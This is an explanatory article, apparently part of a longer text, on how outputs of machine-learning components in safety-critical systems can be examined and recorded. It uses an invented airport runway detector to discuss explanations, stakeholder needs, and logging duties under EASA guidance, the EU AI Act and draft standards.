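# Auditability of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems: who must be able to examine an output, and why

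## What does it mean to audit the output of a learned component?

A machine-learning component is auditable to a given person if that person has the evidence, access, skill and time to examine one of its outputs critically. Auditability is a concern of safety engineering because developers are building these components into aircraft, cars, medical imaging and traffic control. When a component raises a false alarm or overlooks an obstacle, an operator has seconds to work out what happened, an incident team has hours, and an investigator or outside auditor has months. No written rule explains the output, so these people depend on records, tests and explanations, any of which can be missing or misleading.

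The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems. A learned component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. Its output is whatever it passes to a person or to the next part of the system, such as a classification, prediction, recommendation or command.

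### A runway detector

The example used from here on is invented. An airport points a camera at a runway, and a learned detector processes 10 frames a second. It scores each frame from 0 to 1 for the presence of a vehicle. When the score exceeds 0.7, a warning appears on the tower controller's screen.

The detector draws boxes around the objects in a frame and then labels each box. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a road-sign detector that works the same way as its worked example. Either step can fail without the other. The detector may miss a fire truck, place the truck on the runway when it is on the adjacent taxiway, or label a flock of birds "vehicle".

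The score is the detector's confidence, its estimate of how likely it is to be right. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often the detector is right over many cases, so that eight in ten of the frames scoring 0.8 show a vehicle. Even then, about three in ten of the alarms scoring just above 0.7 will be false, and the airport accepted those false alarms when it chose that threshold. Many scores are badly calibrated. Engineers need comparatively little data to correct this, according to the National Academies, but the data must resemble what the component meets after deployment as closely as possible. The data may no longer match after the runway is resurfaced or the season changes.

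The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the component and showed that it works. For the detector it might be daylight, visibility above two kilometres and no snow on the ground. Ideally the system would detect when conditions are outside this domain and stop operating. But the check for fog may itself be a learned component that uses camera images, and it would then make errors of its own.

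An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output or how it behaves in general. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. "The model labeled this picture a bear because of the snow" is a local explanation, since it concerns one output. "The model uses snow as evidence of bears" is a global explanation, and establishing it takes many pictures. Both kinds can misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed.

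### Where tracing breaks off

Developers of safety-critical systems have traditionally followed the V-model, working down from requirements through design to code, then back up through tests that check the result against the requirements. Suppose the runway warning came from a conventional program that reads a ground radar. The requirement might be to warn the controller whenever an object longer than two metres lies inside the runway boundary. A programmer writes this as a condition in the code, and a tracing document links the requirement to that code and its tests. After a false alarm, an examiner can read the code, look up the radar values and find out whether the fault lay in the requirement, the code or the radar.

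The camera detector, by contrast, is learned from examples. Its developers collect a training set of *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), in which each *x* is a frame and each *y* is the correct answer, usually supplied by a person. A single high-definition colour frame contains more than six million numbers. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* links the two, so that y = f(x), and they look for a function *h* that approximates it. A loss function measures how far the answers of *h* are from the correct ones, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be millions or billions, to reduce the loss. Nobody writes down what a vehicle looks like. According to the National Academies, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". The developers could not easily write a better one, because it is unclear how to specify formally that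 an image contains a car.

An examiner cannot trace a frame's score of 0.83 to a line of code, because the score results from the parameters acting together. The National Academies consider it currently impossible to inspect the internals of a large network for errors and gaps in coverage, and describe extracting causal explanations from the parameters as an active area of research. The training set is also a poor substitute for a written requirement, because it can never include every possible input. Safety rests on the assumption that an input between known examples will get a response between their labels, but nobody can look up whether a wet runway at sunrise lies "between" the examples in that sense.

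An examiner can also infer less from a wrong output than in conventional software. When a conventional program produces an output that violates the requirement, the program has a defect. Learned components are expected to make some errors. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent, whereas the methods behind current safety-critical software allow failure rates below 10⁻⁹. The first figure counts wrong labels and the second counts subsystem failures, but the gap is too wide for that difference to matter much. The examiner must therefore ask whether an error is among those the designers knew about and accepted, or has a systematic cause and will recur in the same conditions, such as on wet mornings, and a single output isn't enough to tell.

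Sources differ on how far the established methods for assuring conventional software apply to learned components. Paterson and colleagues hold that they do not apply at all. The National Academies write only that code analysis and requirements tracing "may not be sufficient". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026), likewise says only that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down level by level.

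The milder view fits the runway detector better, because much of it remains traceable. The threshold of 0.7 and the step that resizes each frame are ordinary code. Paterson and colleagues themselves offer a partial remedy in AMLAS, a six-stage process. It begins with the safety requirements of the whole system, derives requirements for the learned component and then for its data, and continues through training, testing and deployment. The result is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the component is safe enough to use. An examiner could use it to trace the hazard "controller unaware of a vehicle" to a requirement for, say, 400 training frames of a wet runway at dawn, and could check that the developers collected them. The safety case cannot show what the model learned from those frames. Developers have to find that out by experiment, for instance by changing the background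 of an image and seeing whether the score changes.

### What one alarm requires

At 06:42 on a wet morning, the detector scores a frame 0.83. The warning appears, the controller tells a landing aircraft to go around, and an inspection of the runway finds no vehicle. To examine that output, somebody would need the following.

| Item | For the 06:42 alarm | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The frame as the model received it, after resizing and correction for light, and the seconds of video before it | Whether anything like a vehicle was in view |
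| Model version | The parameter file and image-processing code in use that morning | Whether the airport was running the model that the developer had tested |
| Settings | The 0.7 threshold and the area of the image that counts as runway | Whether a different setting would have kept the warning off the screen |
| Output | The score of 0.83, the label, the position of the box and the time | What the detector passed on |
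| The controller's view and actions | The warning as it looked on the screen, the other information on display, the instruction to the pilot, and the time of each | Whether the output influenced the decision |

With the input, model version and settings, an engineer can run the same model again on the recorded frame. If the score is again 0.83, the engineer can start to experiment, perhaps by masking a bright puddle to see whether the score falls sharply. If it is 0.41, the record is wrong or incomplete, and any explanation computed from the replay concerns a different event from the one in the tower. Even a successful replay does not show why the model gave the score or how the controller interpreted the warning, so the last row of the table has to come from the tower.

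A missed vehicle is harder to examine. A score of 0.55 is too low to put an alarm on the screen, so a system that stores only its alarms keeps no record of the miss.

### Auditability and its neighbours

Transparency, explainability and traceability all contribute to auditability, but the 06:42 alarm shows that a system can have any of them without being auditable. EASA treats transparency and explainability as one theme, covering the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. For auditing, it is better to separate them. Transparency is disclosure about the system. The detector's manual may state that the developer never tested it at sunrise, which is useful, but nobody can examine a particular alarm with a manual. Explainability is the ability to explain outputs. A tool meant to highlight the regions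 of the image that raised the score gives the detector some explainability, but it helps little a month later if the airport has deleted the frame, and its value is doubtful at any time if the highlighted regions are not the ones that raised the score.

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how the system was functioning at a given time. The term is acquiring an official meaning in Europe through prEN 18229-1, a draft standard on logging that forms the first part of the *AI trustworthiness framework*. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, has sent the May 2026 draft out for comment, and its text may still change. The draft defines traceability broadly as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. A note defines it more narrowly, for the record-keeping article of the EU's AI Act, as the ability to reconstruct from automatic logs "a sufficient account of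 how the system was functioning". The account must allow an authority or the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market) to verify that the system was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

This falls well short of auditability. The note mentions the authority and the provider, but not the controller, the airport or any independent investigator. It also concerns conformity, and a detector that conforms can still be wrong. On the wet morning, the detector may have been running the approved version for the approved purpose when it raised the false alarm. The draft does help with missed vehicles, at least in principle, because its definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to occur.

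Auditability depends on who is examining the output. A laboratory engineer with the complete record and a week available can audit the 06:42 alarm thoroughly. The controller, with an aircraft on final approach, only has time to look out of the window and glance at the ground radar. An investigator may have the skill and several months, but still be unable to audit the alarm without the right to see the parameter file.

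### The two European instruments

The European texts most directly relevant to these needs are the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems across many sectors, and EASA's guidance on what trustworthy AI should mean in aviation.

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and was to enter into force three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because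 of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. If a type of system is already on the market by the relevant date, the duties will apply only once its design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities.

The Act applies directly to medical devices, but only a few of its articles apply to civil aviation, motor vehicles and, since the Omnibus, machinery. The European Union expects these sectors' own laws to adopt the high-risk requirements eventually. In aviation, the Commission must take those requirements "into account" when it writes rules for AI safety components, which is a looser obligation than applying them. A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its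 failure would endanger them. The runway detector appears to meet both tests. Its maker's duty to keep logs will come from aviation law, once that law includes one, rather than from the Act.

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people have in their operation. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems cooperate with one and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention in real time. The runway detector is Level 1 because it informs a controller, who then decides. Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" with draft specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's high-risk requirements. In June 2026 it published a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement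 learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August.

The draft specifications had not become rules by 10 September 2026, when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. Because the rulemaking task extends to aerodromes, any specific European requirements for a runway detector would probably come from that second proposal.

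## Who needs to examine an output, and for what purpose?

Several people may want to examine the 06:42 alarm, for different reasons. The controller wants to know whether there is a vehicle on the runway. The engineer who maintains the detector wants to know why it gave a wet, empty runway a score of 0.83. If there had been a collision, a lawyer for an injured passenger would want to know who chose the threshold of 0.7 and on what advice.

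Three published schemes group the people who need to examine an output. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists eight classes of stakeholder for machine learning in critical systems of all kinds. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, names five groups. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 lists four groups of roles for aviation. All three schemes include the person who uses the system, the authority that approves it and the investigator. They differ over passengers, bystanders, lawyers and insurers.

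### Eight classes and six purposes

McDermid and colleagues, who are safety researchers at the University of York, define each class by its relation to the system:

- Prediction-recipients, such as hospital patients and mortgage applicants, do not use the system, but its outputs affect them directly.
- End users, such as car drivers, use the system and feel its effects.
- Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, use the system on behalf of others. Its outputs don't affect them directly, but they may be legally and morally accountable for what follows. The runway controller belongs here.
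- Service providers put the system forward for authorisation and vouch for it once it is in use.
- Regulatory agencies approve the system and oversee its continued safe use.
- Accident and incident investigators analyse what happened and recommend ways to prevent a repetition.
- Lawyers and courts determine who is liable for harm.
- Insurers cover the financial risk, and may impose stricter standards than the regulator does.

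These people seek explanations for six purposes. Clarity about the model or its output comes first, because the other five depend on it. Compliance means checking the system against law, regulation or good practice. Confidence means deciding how far to rely on an output before acting on it, and is distinct from the score that the detector computes. Consent and control mean being able to accept a recommendation knowingly or to take over from an automated system. Challenge means contesting an output, and continual improvement means using what went wrong to improve the system. One person can have several of these purposes. The controller needs confidence at 06:42 and may want to challenge the detector's record at a staff meeting a week later.

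An explanation can come before an output, at the same time or afterwards. McDermid and colleagues combine purpose and timing in a table that suggests technical methods for six situations. These include interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to read directly, such as small decision trees. Permutation feature importance shuffles the values of one input at random and measures how much worse the model performs. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP divide the credit for an output among the inputs, though TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees. DeepLIFT does something similar for neural networks by comparing the network's activity on the actual input with its activity on a neutral one, such as a black image. A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different output. Adversarial examples are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make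 the model err. Influential instances are the training examples that had the most effect on the model.

| Who, and in what situation | Purpose | Timing | Methods for the model as a whole | Methods for one output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances | None |
| Service provider deploying a system | Confidence, compliance, possibly improvement | Before deployment | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential instances | None |
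| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Permutation feature importance, counterfactual explanations, TreeSHAP | KernelSHAP, counterfactual explanations |
| End user | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | None | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |
| Expert user | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Permutation feature importance, interpretable models | Interpretable models, counterfactual explanations |
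| Prediction-recipient | Challenge | With the decision | None | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, interpretable models |

Regulators need to understand the model before it has produced any output in service, so they get only global explanations, while investigators get both local and global ones. The paper also calls for explanations of the data. Investigators again get both kinds, since the problem may be one bad label or a whole season missing from the training set.

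The methods are examples, and some would not work for the runway system. TreeSHAP, for instance, does not work on a camera detector built from a neural network. The classes and purposes are better supported, but only by the authors' own experience of working with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm how the two are related. "After the incident" is also too coarse for safety work, because it covers both the airport's duty manager at 06:50 and an investigator a year later.

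### Grades of transparency in IEEE 7001

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that became the IEEE standard. The draft rates a system's transparency separately for five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident and accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each rating runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5, so a system may reach level 4 for investigators and level 1 for users. Transparency here means any honest information about the causes of an action, in a form meaningful to the recipient, so it includes logs and explanations as well as disclosure about the system.

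Winfield and colleagues give these levels for robots, in shortened wording:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A manual in the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
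| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | As level 2, in a log that follows an existing open or industry standard and also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, with tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

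Unlike the levels for investigators, those for users are not cumulative, so a designer may offer users a simulation instead of a plain manual. The draft leaves level 5 for users blank, but the published standard has five levels for every group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The published wording therefore probably differs from the draft's elsewhere too.

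The levels for the remaining groups cover other kinds of material. Certifiers start with documents on how the maker tested the system, and at higher levels may need the source code and everything required to repeat the tests. If the system learns, that includes what the training data contains and where it came from. Lawyers and expert witnesses use what the other groups have, plus evidence about the company, such as its quality management and its assessment of ethical risks.

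For investigators, the step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for learned components. The IEEE Standards Association notes that when driverless cars crashed, their simple event recorders showed what went wrong but not why. Level 4 is meant to fill that gap by logging reasons. The runway detector has no written rule to log, so its developer would have to run an explanation method and log the result as the "reason" for the score of 0.83, even though it may not reflect how the detector produced that score. The draft requires honest information, which ought to exclude a misleading reason. But the test for each level is whether the feature is demonstrably present, and an assessor could find a "reasons" field in the log without learning whether its contents are true.

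Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters sometimes struggled to foresee why a group would want transparency, and that it was hard to decide what to require without knowing the purpose. McDermid and colleagues' list of purposes helps with this, but neither scheme specifies how quickly the information must arrive.

### EASA's division of audiences

EASA identifies four groups: those who develop an AI application, those who approve it, those who work with it in operation, and those who analyse afterwards what it did, including maintenance staff and safety investigators. It then combines the four into two audiences. Developers, certifiers and analysts want a very detailed view of how the system works internally, whereas pilots and controllers want explanations suited to the operation in progress. The Concept Paper sets separate objectives for each audience, and the applicant, the organisation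 seeking approval, has to meet them.

Two objectives concern the audience that wants detail. Under EXP-01, the applicant should list everyone other than end users who needs explainability at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training and qualifications. For the runway detector, the developer would have to state whether it expects the airport's maintenance engineer to be able to read a map of highlighted pixels. Under EXP-02, the applicant should describe what each person or group needs. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect residual bias in the model, and support the absence of unintended behaviour.

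EASA's objective EXP-02 is of limited use to investigators because it requires only the explainability "necessary to support the development and learning assurance processes". Learning assurance is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in how the model learned. An investigator who wants to know what happened at a particular moment in operation has a different purpose, and has to rely on EASA's separate objective on recording operational data.

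EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to need explainability at every system level, with the amount depending on how critical the system is. For end users, the need itself depends on the level. At Level 1A, where the system augments what a person perceives, EASA sees no need for explanations beyond what existing human-factors guidance provides. One example is an enhanced cockpit display of surrounding traffic. The runway detector is probably Level 1A as well, since it points out a vehicle and recommends nothing. But the existing guidance is uneven. Large aeroplanes have a detailed certification specification for flight-deck design. In air traffic management, EASA found no domain-wide requirements to which it could attach human-factors requirements for AI. It refers applicants to voluntary methods instead, so the controller, who has the least time to examine an output, also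 has the weakest guarantee of a usable explanation.

### Five examiners of one alarm

The table below applies the three schemes to the runway. The times are illustrative. The certifier and the court would probably be interested in the alarm only if it was part of a pattern or caused harm.

| Examiner | Question asked | Time available | Expertise | Decision that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
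| Tower controller | Is there a vehicle on the runway now? | Seconds | Air traffic control, with little or no machine learning | Whether to send the landing aircraft around |
| Airport incident team | What probably happened, and could it happen again this morning? | Minutes to hours | Airport operations and maintenance, perhaps with the developer on the telephone | Whether to keep the detector running, restrict it or switch it off |
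| Safety investigator | Which events and conditions, human and technical, led to the outcome? | Weeks to years | Accident investigation, with outside specialists for the model | Which changes to recommend |
| Certifier | Does the detector perform as required throughout its operational design domain? | Months before approval, less after a serious event | Safety assurance, with varying knowledge of machine learning | Whether to approve the detector, limit its use or withdraw approval |
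| Court | Who had a duty to prevent the harm, and did a failure in that duty cause it? | Months to years | Law, with expert witnesses | Who is liable, and for how much |

None of the three schemes gives the incident team a group of its own. McDermid and colleagues mention in a note to their table that service providers may investigate failures of their own service. EASA groups maintenance staff with safety investigators, although a maintenance engineer may have to decide before the next wave of arrivals, while an investigator can wait for laboratory results. An applicant who copied any of the schemes unchanged could easily build a tool for investigators and assume it would also serve the incident team.

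The expertise column describes what people would need, which some of them may not have. In its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA suggests that regulators ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need for proportionate oversight, and which parts they can review directly. A certifier who cannot interpret tests of a neural network must commission someone else to interpret them.

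### Why one explanation cannot serve everyone

An aircraft two kilometres from the runway at 70 metres a second will reach it in less than half a minute. In that time the controller has to notice the warning, judge it, speak to the pilot and leave the pilot time to respond. A useful explanation might be a box around the suspected vehicle on the live picture, which the controller can compare with the view from the window. A ranked list of the image regions that raised the score would take longer to read and wouldn't settle whether a vehicle is there.

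Computing an explanation also takes time. McDermid and colleagues produced DeepLIFT charts for two hospital models in one to two minutes on a modest computer. Each chart summarised a whole model, so explaining a single frame might take less time, but the figure is a rough guide. McDermid and colleagues suggest using such methods where a slight delay is acceptable, and doubt that explanations during driving would be useful to drivers in practice. Yet their own table recommends KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT to end users at the moment of decision, which makes sense for a loan applicant but very little for somebody supervising a moving vehicle.

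A summary short enough for the controller leaves out details that the engineer and the investigator need. Suppose the detector scored four successive frames 0.31, 0.34, 0.83 and 0.36. The screen shows "vehicle on runway", which is all the controller can use. An engineer looking at the scores would see that they jumped for a tenth of a second and fell back, which might happen if the sun caught a puddle but would not if a truck were parked there. If the airport kept only the message on the screen, the investigator could not tell a momentary glitch from a steady misreading of the scene, and the two need different repairs.

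Winfield and colleagues describe how the drafters of the IEEE standard debated whether a plain log is sufficient or whether people need an explanation that puts the log in context. An explanation produced by the system is an interpretation, and can introduce bias or error of its own. The controller has time only for an interpretation, but an investigator has more time and should be able to set the interpretation aside and work from the scores and frames.

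In one of McDermid and colleagues' examples, a single chart was useful to several audiences, which seems at first to count against the argument so far. They trained two neural networks on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5 and 87.1 percent, but the DeepLIFT charts showed that they relied on different information. One gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, and substantial weight to factors clinicians normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The other gave more weight to age and gender.

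A developer could use these charts to choose between the networks, and a regulator could use them to investigate discrimination, though the authors warn that a model which ignores gender is not necessarily the fairer one. A clinician could learn from them which network's reasoning is more like a colleague's. All three can use the same charts because their questions are about a model's general behavior across many patients. A clinician deciding about one patient needs a local explanation, perhaps a counterfactual showing what change in the patient's condition would have reversed the prediction.

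Even the best technical explanation is incomplete for a court. Explanation methods can describe which inputs a model weighted heavily, but McDermid and colleagues point out that they cannot justify the weighting. The people who chose the data, the targets and the balance between kinds of error have to justify it. Highlighted pixels might show that a puddle caused the alarm, but the court would need risk assessments and meeting minutes to judge whether the airport was reasonable to set the threshold at 0.7.

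None of these sources measured how much worse people perform with an explanation meant for someone else. EASA only states that details of a model's inner workings could be very useful to a developer and incomprehensible to an end user. The case for separate explanations therefore rests mainly on the differences in time and in the decisions to be made, which are clear without an experiment. Separate explanations can still use the same methods and records. EASA allows applicants to use the same explanation methods for both of its audiences, and the airport could keep one detailed record and present it differently to each examiner.

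### Do affected people have a claim of their own?

The three schemes differ most in how they treat people who neither operate the system nor oversee it. McDermid and colleagues argue that prediction-recipients should "always be the core focus of ethics and safety" and should be able to challenge an output about themselves. They support this partly with data protection law, under which an automated prediction about an identifiable person is personal data. They also count people whom a prediction system leaves out as prediction-recipients. IEEE's standard puts the public and bystanders in a separate group but requires less for them. At the lowest level, a system must make clear that it is autonomous. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects, none of which would let a bystander examine a particular output. EASA's four groups include neither passengers nor the public.

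On the runway, the risk people bear gives them a stronger claim to examine the detector's output than data protection does. If the detector misses a fire truck, the driver may be killed, and the airport and the developer may both prefer that nobody look closely at the reason. No other examiner is certain to protect the interest that people in the driver's position have in the output. The argument from data protection is weak here because the detector makes no prediction about any passenger and labels the driver only as part of a "vehicle".

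Giving affected people direct access has practical drawbacks. Few would have the expertise to interpret a frame and a parameter file. Openness can also conflict with security and privacy, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge, and a published list of the conditions in which a runway detector fails could help a saboteur. In aviation, certifiers and investigators usually act on the public's behalf. That works after a crash, which the authorities will investigate, but less well for a run of false alarms or near misses that nobody outside the airport hears about. A reasonable compromise would give affected people and their representatives the right to demand an examination and see its findings, without giving each of them the raw record. Patients have a stronger claim to examine an output, because it is about them, they live with the consequences, and they may know something about the case that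 was missing from the model's input.

### Should prevention and liability share material?

Safety investigators and courts may both want the frame, the scores and the controller's account, but the schemes differ on how closely to connect the two groups. McDermid and colleagues place courts in the note to the investigators' column because courts may use similar methods. They add that some investigating bodies, such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive, may start legal proceedings themselves. IEEE's standard treats lawyers and expert witnesses as a separate group but assumes that they will use information available to investigators and will especially need to interpret investigators' findings. EASA acknowledges judicial and internal investigations but limits its guidance to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents and not to establish individual responsibility. European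 and international rules protect those investigations from being used to assign blame.

The argument for sharing evidence between safety investigations and legal proceedings is that both concern the same facts. An injured passenger who cannot obtain the detector's log has to rely on whatever the developer's expert chooses to disclose, and two inquiries working from different records may reach incompatible accounts of the same accident. The argument for separation is that a controller who expects to face a prosecutor has good reason to say as little as possible about why nobody acted on the warning, and the investigator then loses evidence that no machine recorded.

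That second argument is much stronger for testimony than for data. The score of 0.83 is the same whoever reads it, and reading it discourages nobody from speaking. The argument still has some force for data, because a developer who expects its logs to be used in court may design the system to log less, particularly where the law does not specify what to keep. Mandatory recording would remove most of that incentive. Courts could then have the machine's records while investigators kept the interviews confidential. The hardest decision would be whether to give courts the investigator's own analysis, such as a replay suggesting that a puddle caused the alarm, because it is part fact and part opinion and a court may have no other expert able to produce it.

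## What must be recorded so that an output can be reconstructed?

Long before anyone examines the 06:42 alarm, the developer and the airport have decided how much of it an examiner can recover. Replaying the alarm requires the data from that moment and an exact copy of the system that processed the frame. Existing recording rules cover the data in much more detail than the copy.

### EASA's recording objectives

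EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 covers recording in two objectives. Under EXP-09, the applicant should provide a way to record and later retrieve the operational data needed to explain what the system did and how it and its user interacted. EXP-08 adds the results of three monitors that the system should already contain. These check whether the inputs are within the operational design domain, whether the outputs are within the expected performance limits, and whether the confidence is high enough. For the 06:42 alarm, the record would therefore include the result of the detector's fog check as well as the score of 0.83. If the check detected no fog but the video shows some, the examiner has a second fault to explain.

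EASA distinguishes three uses of the recorded data:

| Use | Who does it | What the record should allow | Crash protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the safety of operations | The organisation using the system | Finding each deviation from expected behaviour, with its time and severity; reconstructing the inputs and outputs during it and, where possible, before it; following trends | Not needed |
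| Continuing safety assessment | The applicant | The same | Not needed |
| Accident or incident investigation | The official safety investigator | Reconstructing the sequence of inputs and outputs before the event; identifying unexpected behaviour and any breakdown in communication between system and user | Needed if the system is airborne |

Airlines already do the first kind of monitoring when they collect data from ordinary flights to see how crews use a system. A runway equivalent would be to count false alarms each month and record how controllers responded to them. The applicant assesses the design, for example by checking for drift, a gradual change in the inputs away from what the developer assumed, as might happen when the airport lays new asphalt.

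For both kinds of monitoring, EASA organises the record around deviations, so a person or system must first recognise a deviation. But an investigator starts from an accident and needs the ordinary frames before it as well as the unusual ones. EASA accepts that an investigation may also require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.

Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue at least until the system stops operating. A recorder that switches on only when the detector raises an alarm would start too late. A recorder can also stop too early. Some older flight recorders had impact sensors meant to stop the recording after a crash, but FlightGlobal reported that strong vibration had triggered some of these sensors early, ending the recording before the flight ended. EASA proposed that manufacturers should no longer rely on such sensors alone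 to detect a crash.

Any system needs a recorder that holds data for long periods without power, and the tools and documents for reading it. An airborne system also needs a crashworthy memory on board and some means of finding it in the wreckage. The runway detector needs no crashworthy memory, but the airport would be wise to keep a second copy of the data outside the equipment cabinet in case the cabinet catches fire. EASA says that it is often preferable to send the data to a dedicated recorder than to have the AI system record itself. This also protects the record if the detector's software fails.

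These provisions are guidance, and EASA may revise their "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA says that its proposed Issue 03 extends the framework to operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Recording is more important in these operations because nobody is there to describe what happened. The numbering of the objectives may also be changing. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) lists some of EASA's objectives under two identifiers, such as DM-07 and SU-DM-06, so an applicant who cites EXP-09 should also give the issue number. *Open Consultation for WG-118* (2025), from EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, presents a draft standard on recording systems for drones and other new kinds of aircraft. The draft covers the control station as well as the aircraft.

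### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) lists the three purposes that determine which events are relevant. The logs should help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the airport) monitor its operation.

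Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) imposes the same minimum on the deployer. Each duty covers only the logs under that party's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If the detector's logs go straight to the developer's servers, the airport may have no logs to keep.

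The Act specifies what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. For other systems, the provider has to work out the contents from the three purposes. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that these purposes also limit the duty, since all three concern the system as a whole and none requires a record of what each part contributed. A runway log containing the time, score and software version might therefore satisfy Article 12 even if it included no frames.

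*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, interprets the duty more strictly. It treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It also counts a log as deficient if nobody can link it to a system version well enough to reproduce the result. However, a reference to the input is useless once the airport has deleted the frame. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) suggests that standards could include the inputs themselves in the log, along with the outputs, confidence, model version, any data sources consulted and any external actions.

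Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) recommend logging measures of explainability, such as the credit that SHAP methods assign to each input. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, they examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub and found that developers did not log these measures. The projects were not chiefly safety-critical systems, and only 22 people answered the survey used to check the recommendations. In the runway example, the frame and the model are more useful than a stored explanation, because an engineer can use them to compute that explanation and others later. A stored explanation would be most useful if the replay failed, but nobody could then check whether it was faithful to the model.

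### Two draft standards

The European Commission has asked the standards bodies to turn the logging duty into technical requirements. prEN 18229-1, the draft that supplied the definition of traceability, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN expects to publish the standard in May 2027. If the EU then cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers.

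The draft describes an event as a change, such as one in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, processor load, security status or data quality. The provider must decide which events to log and keep that decision under review. It must also determine how much traceability the system needs, given its intended purpose and the hazardous situations that could arise. A table of traceability levels links the characteristics of those situations to additional requirements.

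The table's first question is whether any of the possible harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better rule than a fixed number of months, because some harms take longer to notice than others. A runway collision is obvious at once, though attributing it might take years. If a learned component misses a tumour on a scan, it may be two years before anyone finds out, and a log kept for only six months would be gone.

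The second draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is an international standard on AI system logging. ISO/IEC (2025) describes it as defining common logging capabilities and an information model, which is a shared structure for log entries. It is designed for use with a risk management system and addresses the conflicts between detailed logging and security, privacy and performance. According to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, developers following the draft would link log entries to design decisions, data flows and governance controls. The European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements, so a provider will probably need both documents.

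Neither draft will directly bind the maker of the runway detector, but EASA's NPA 2025-07 may lead to similar duties, since it responds to the section of the Act that contains Article 12.

### Recorders in road vehicles

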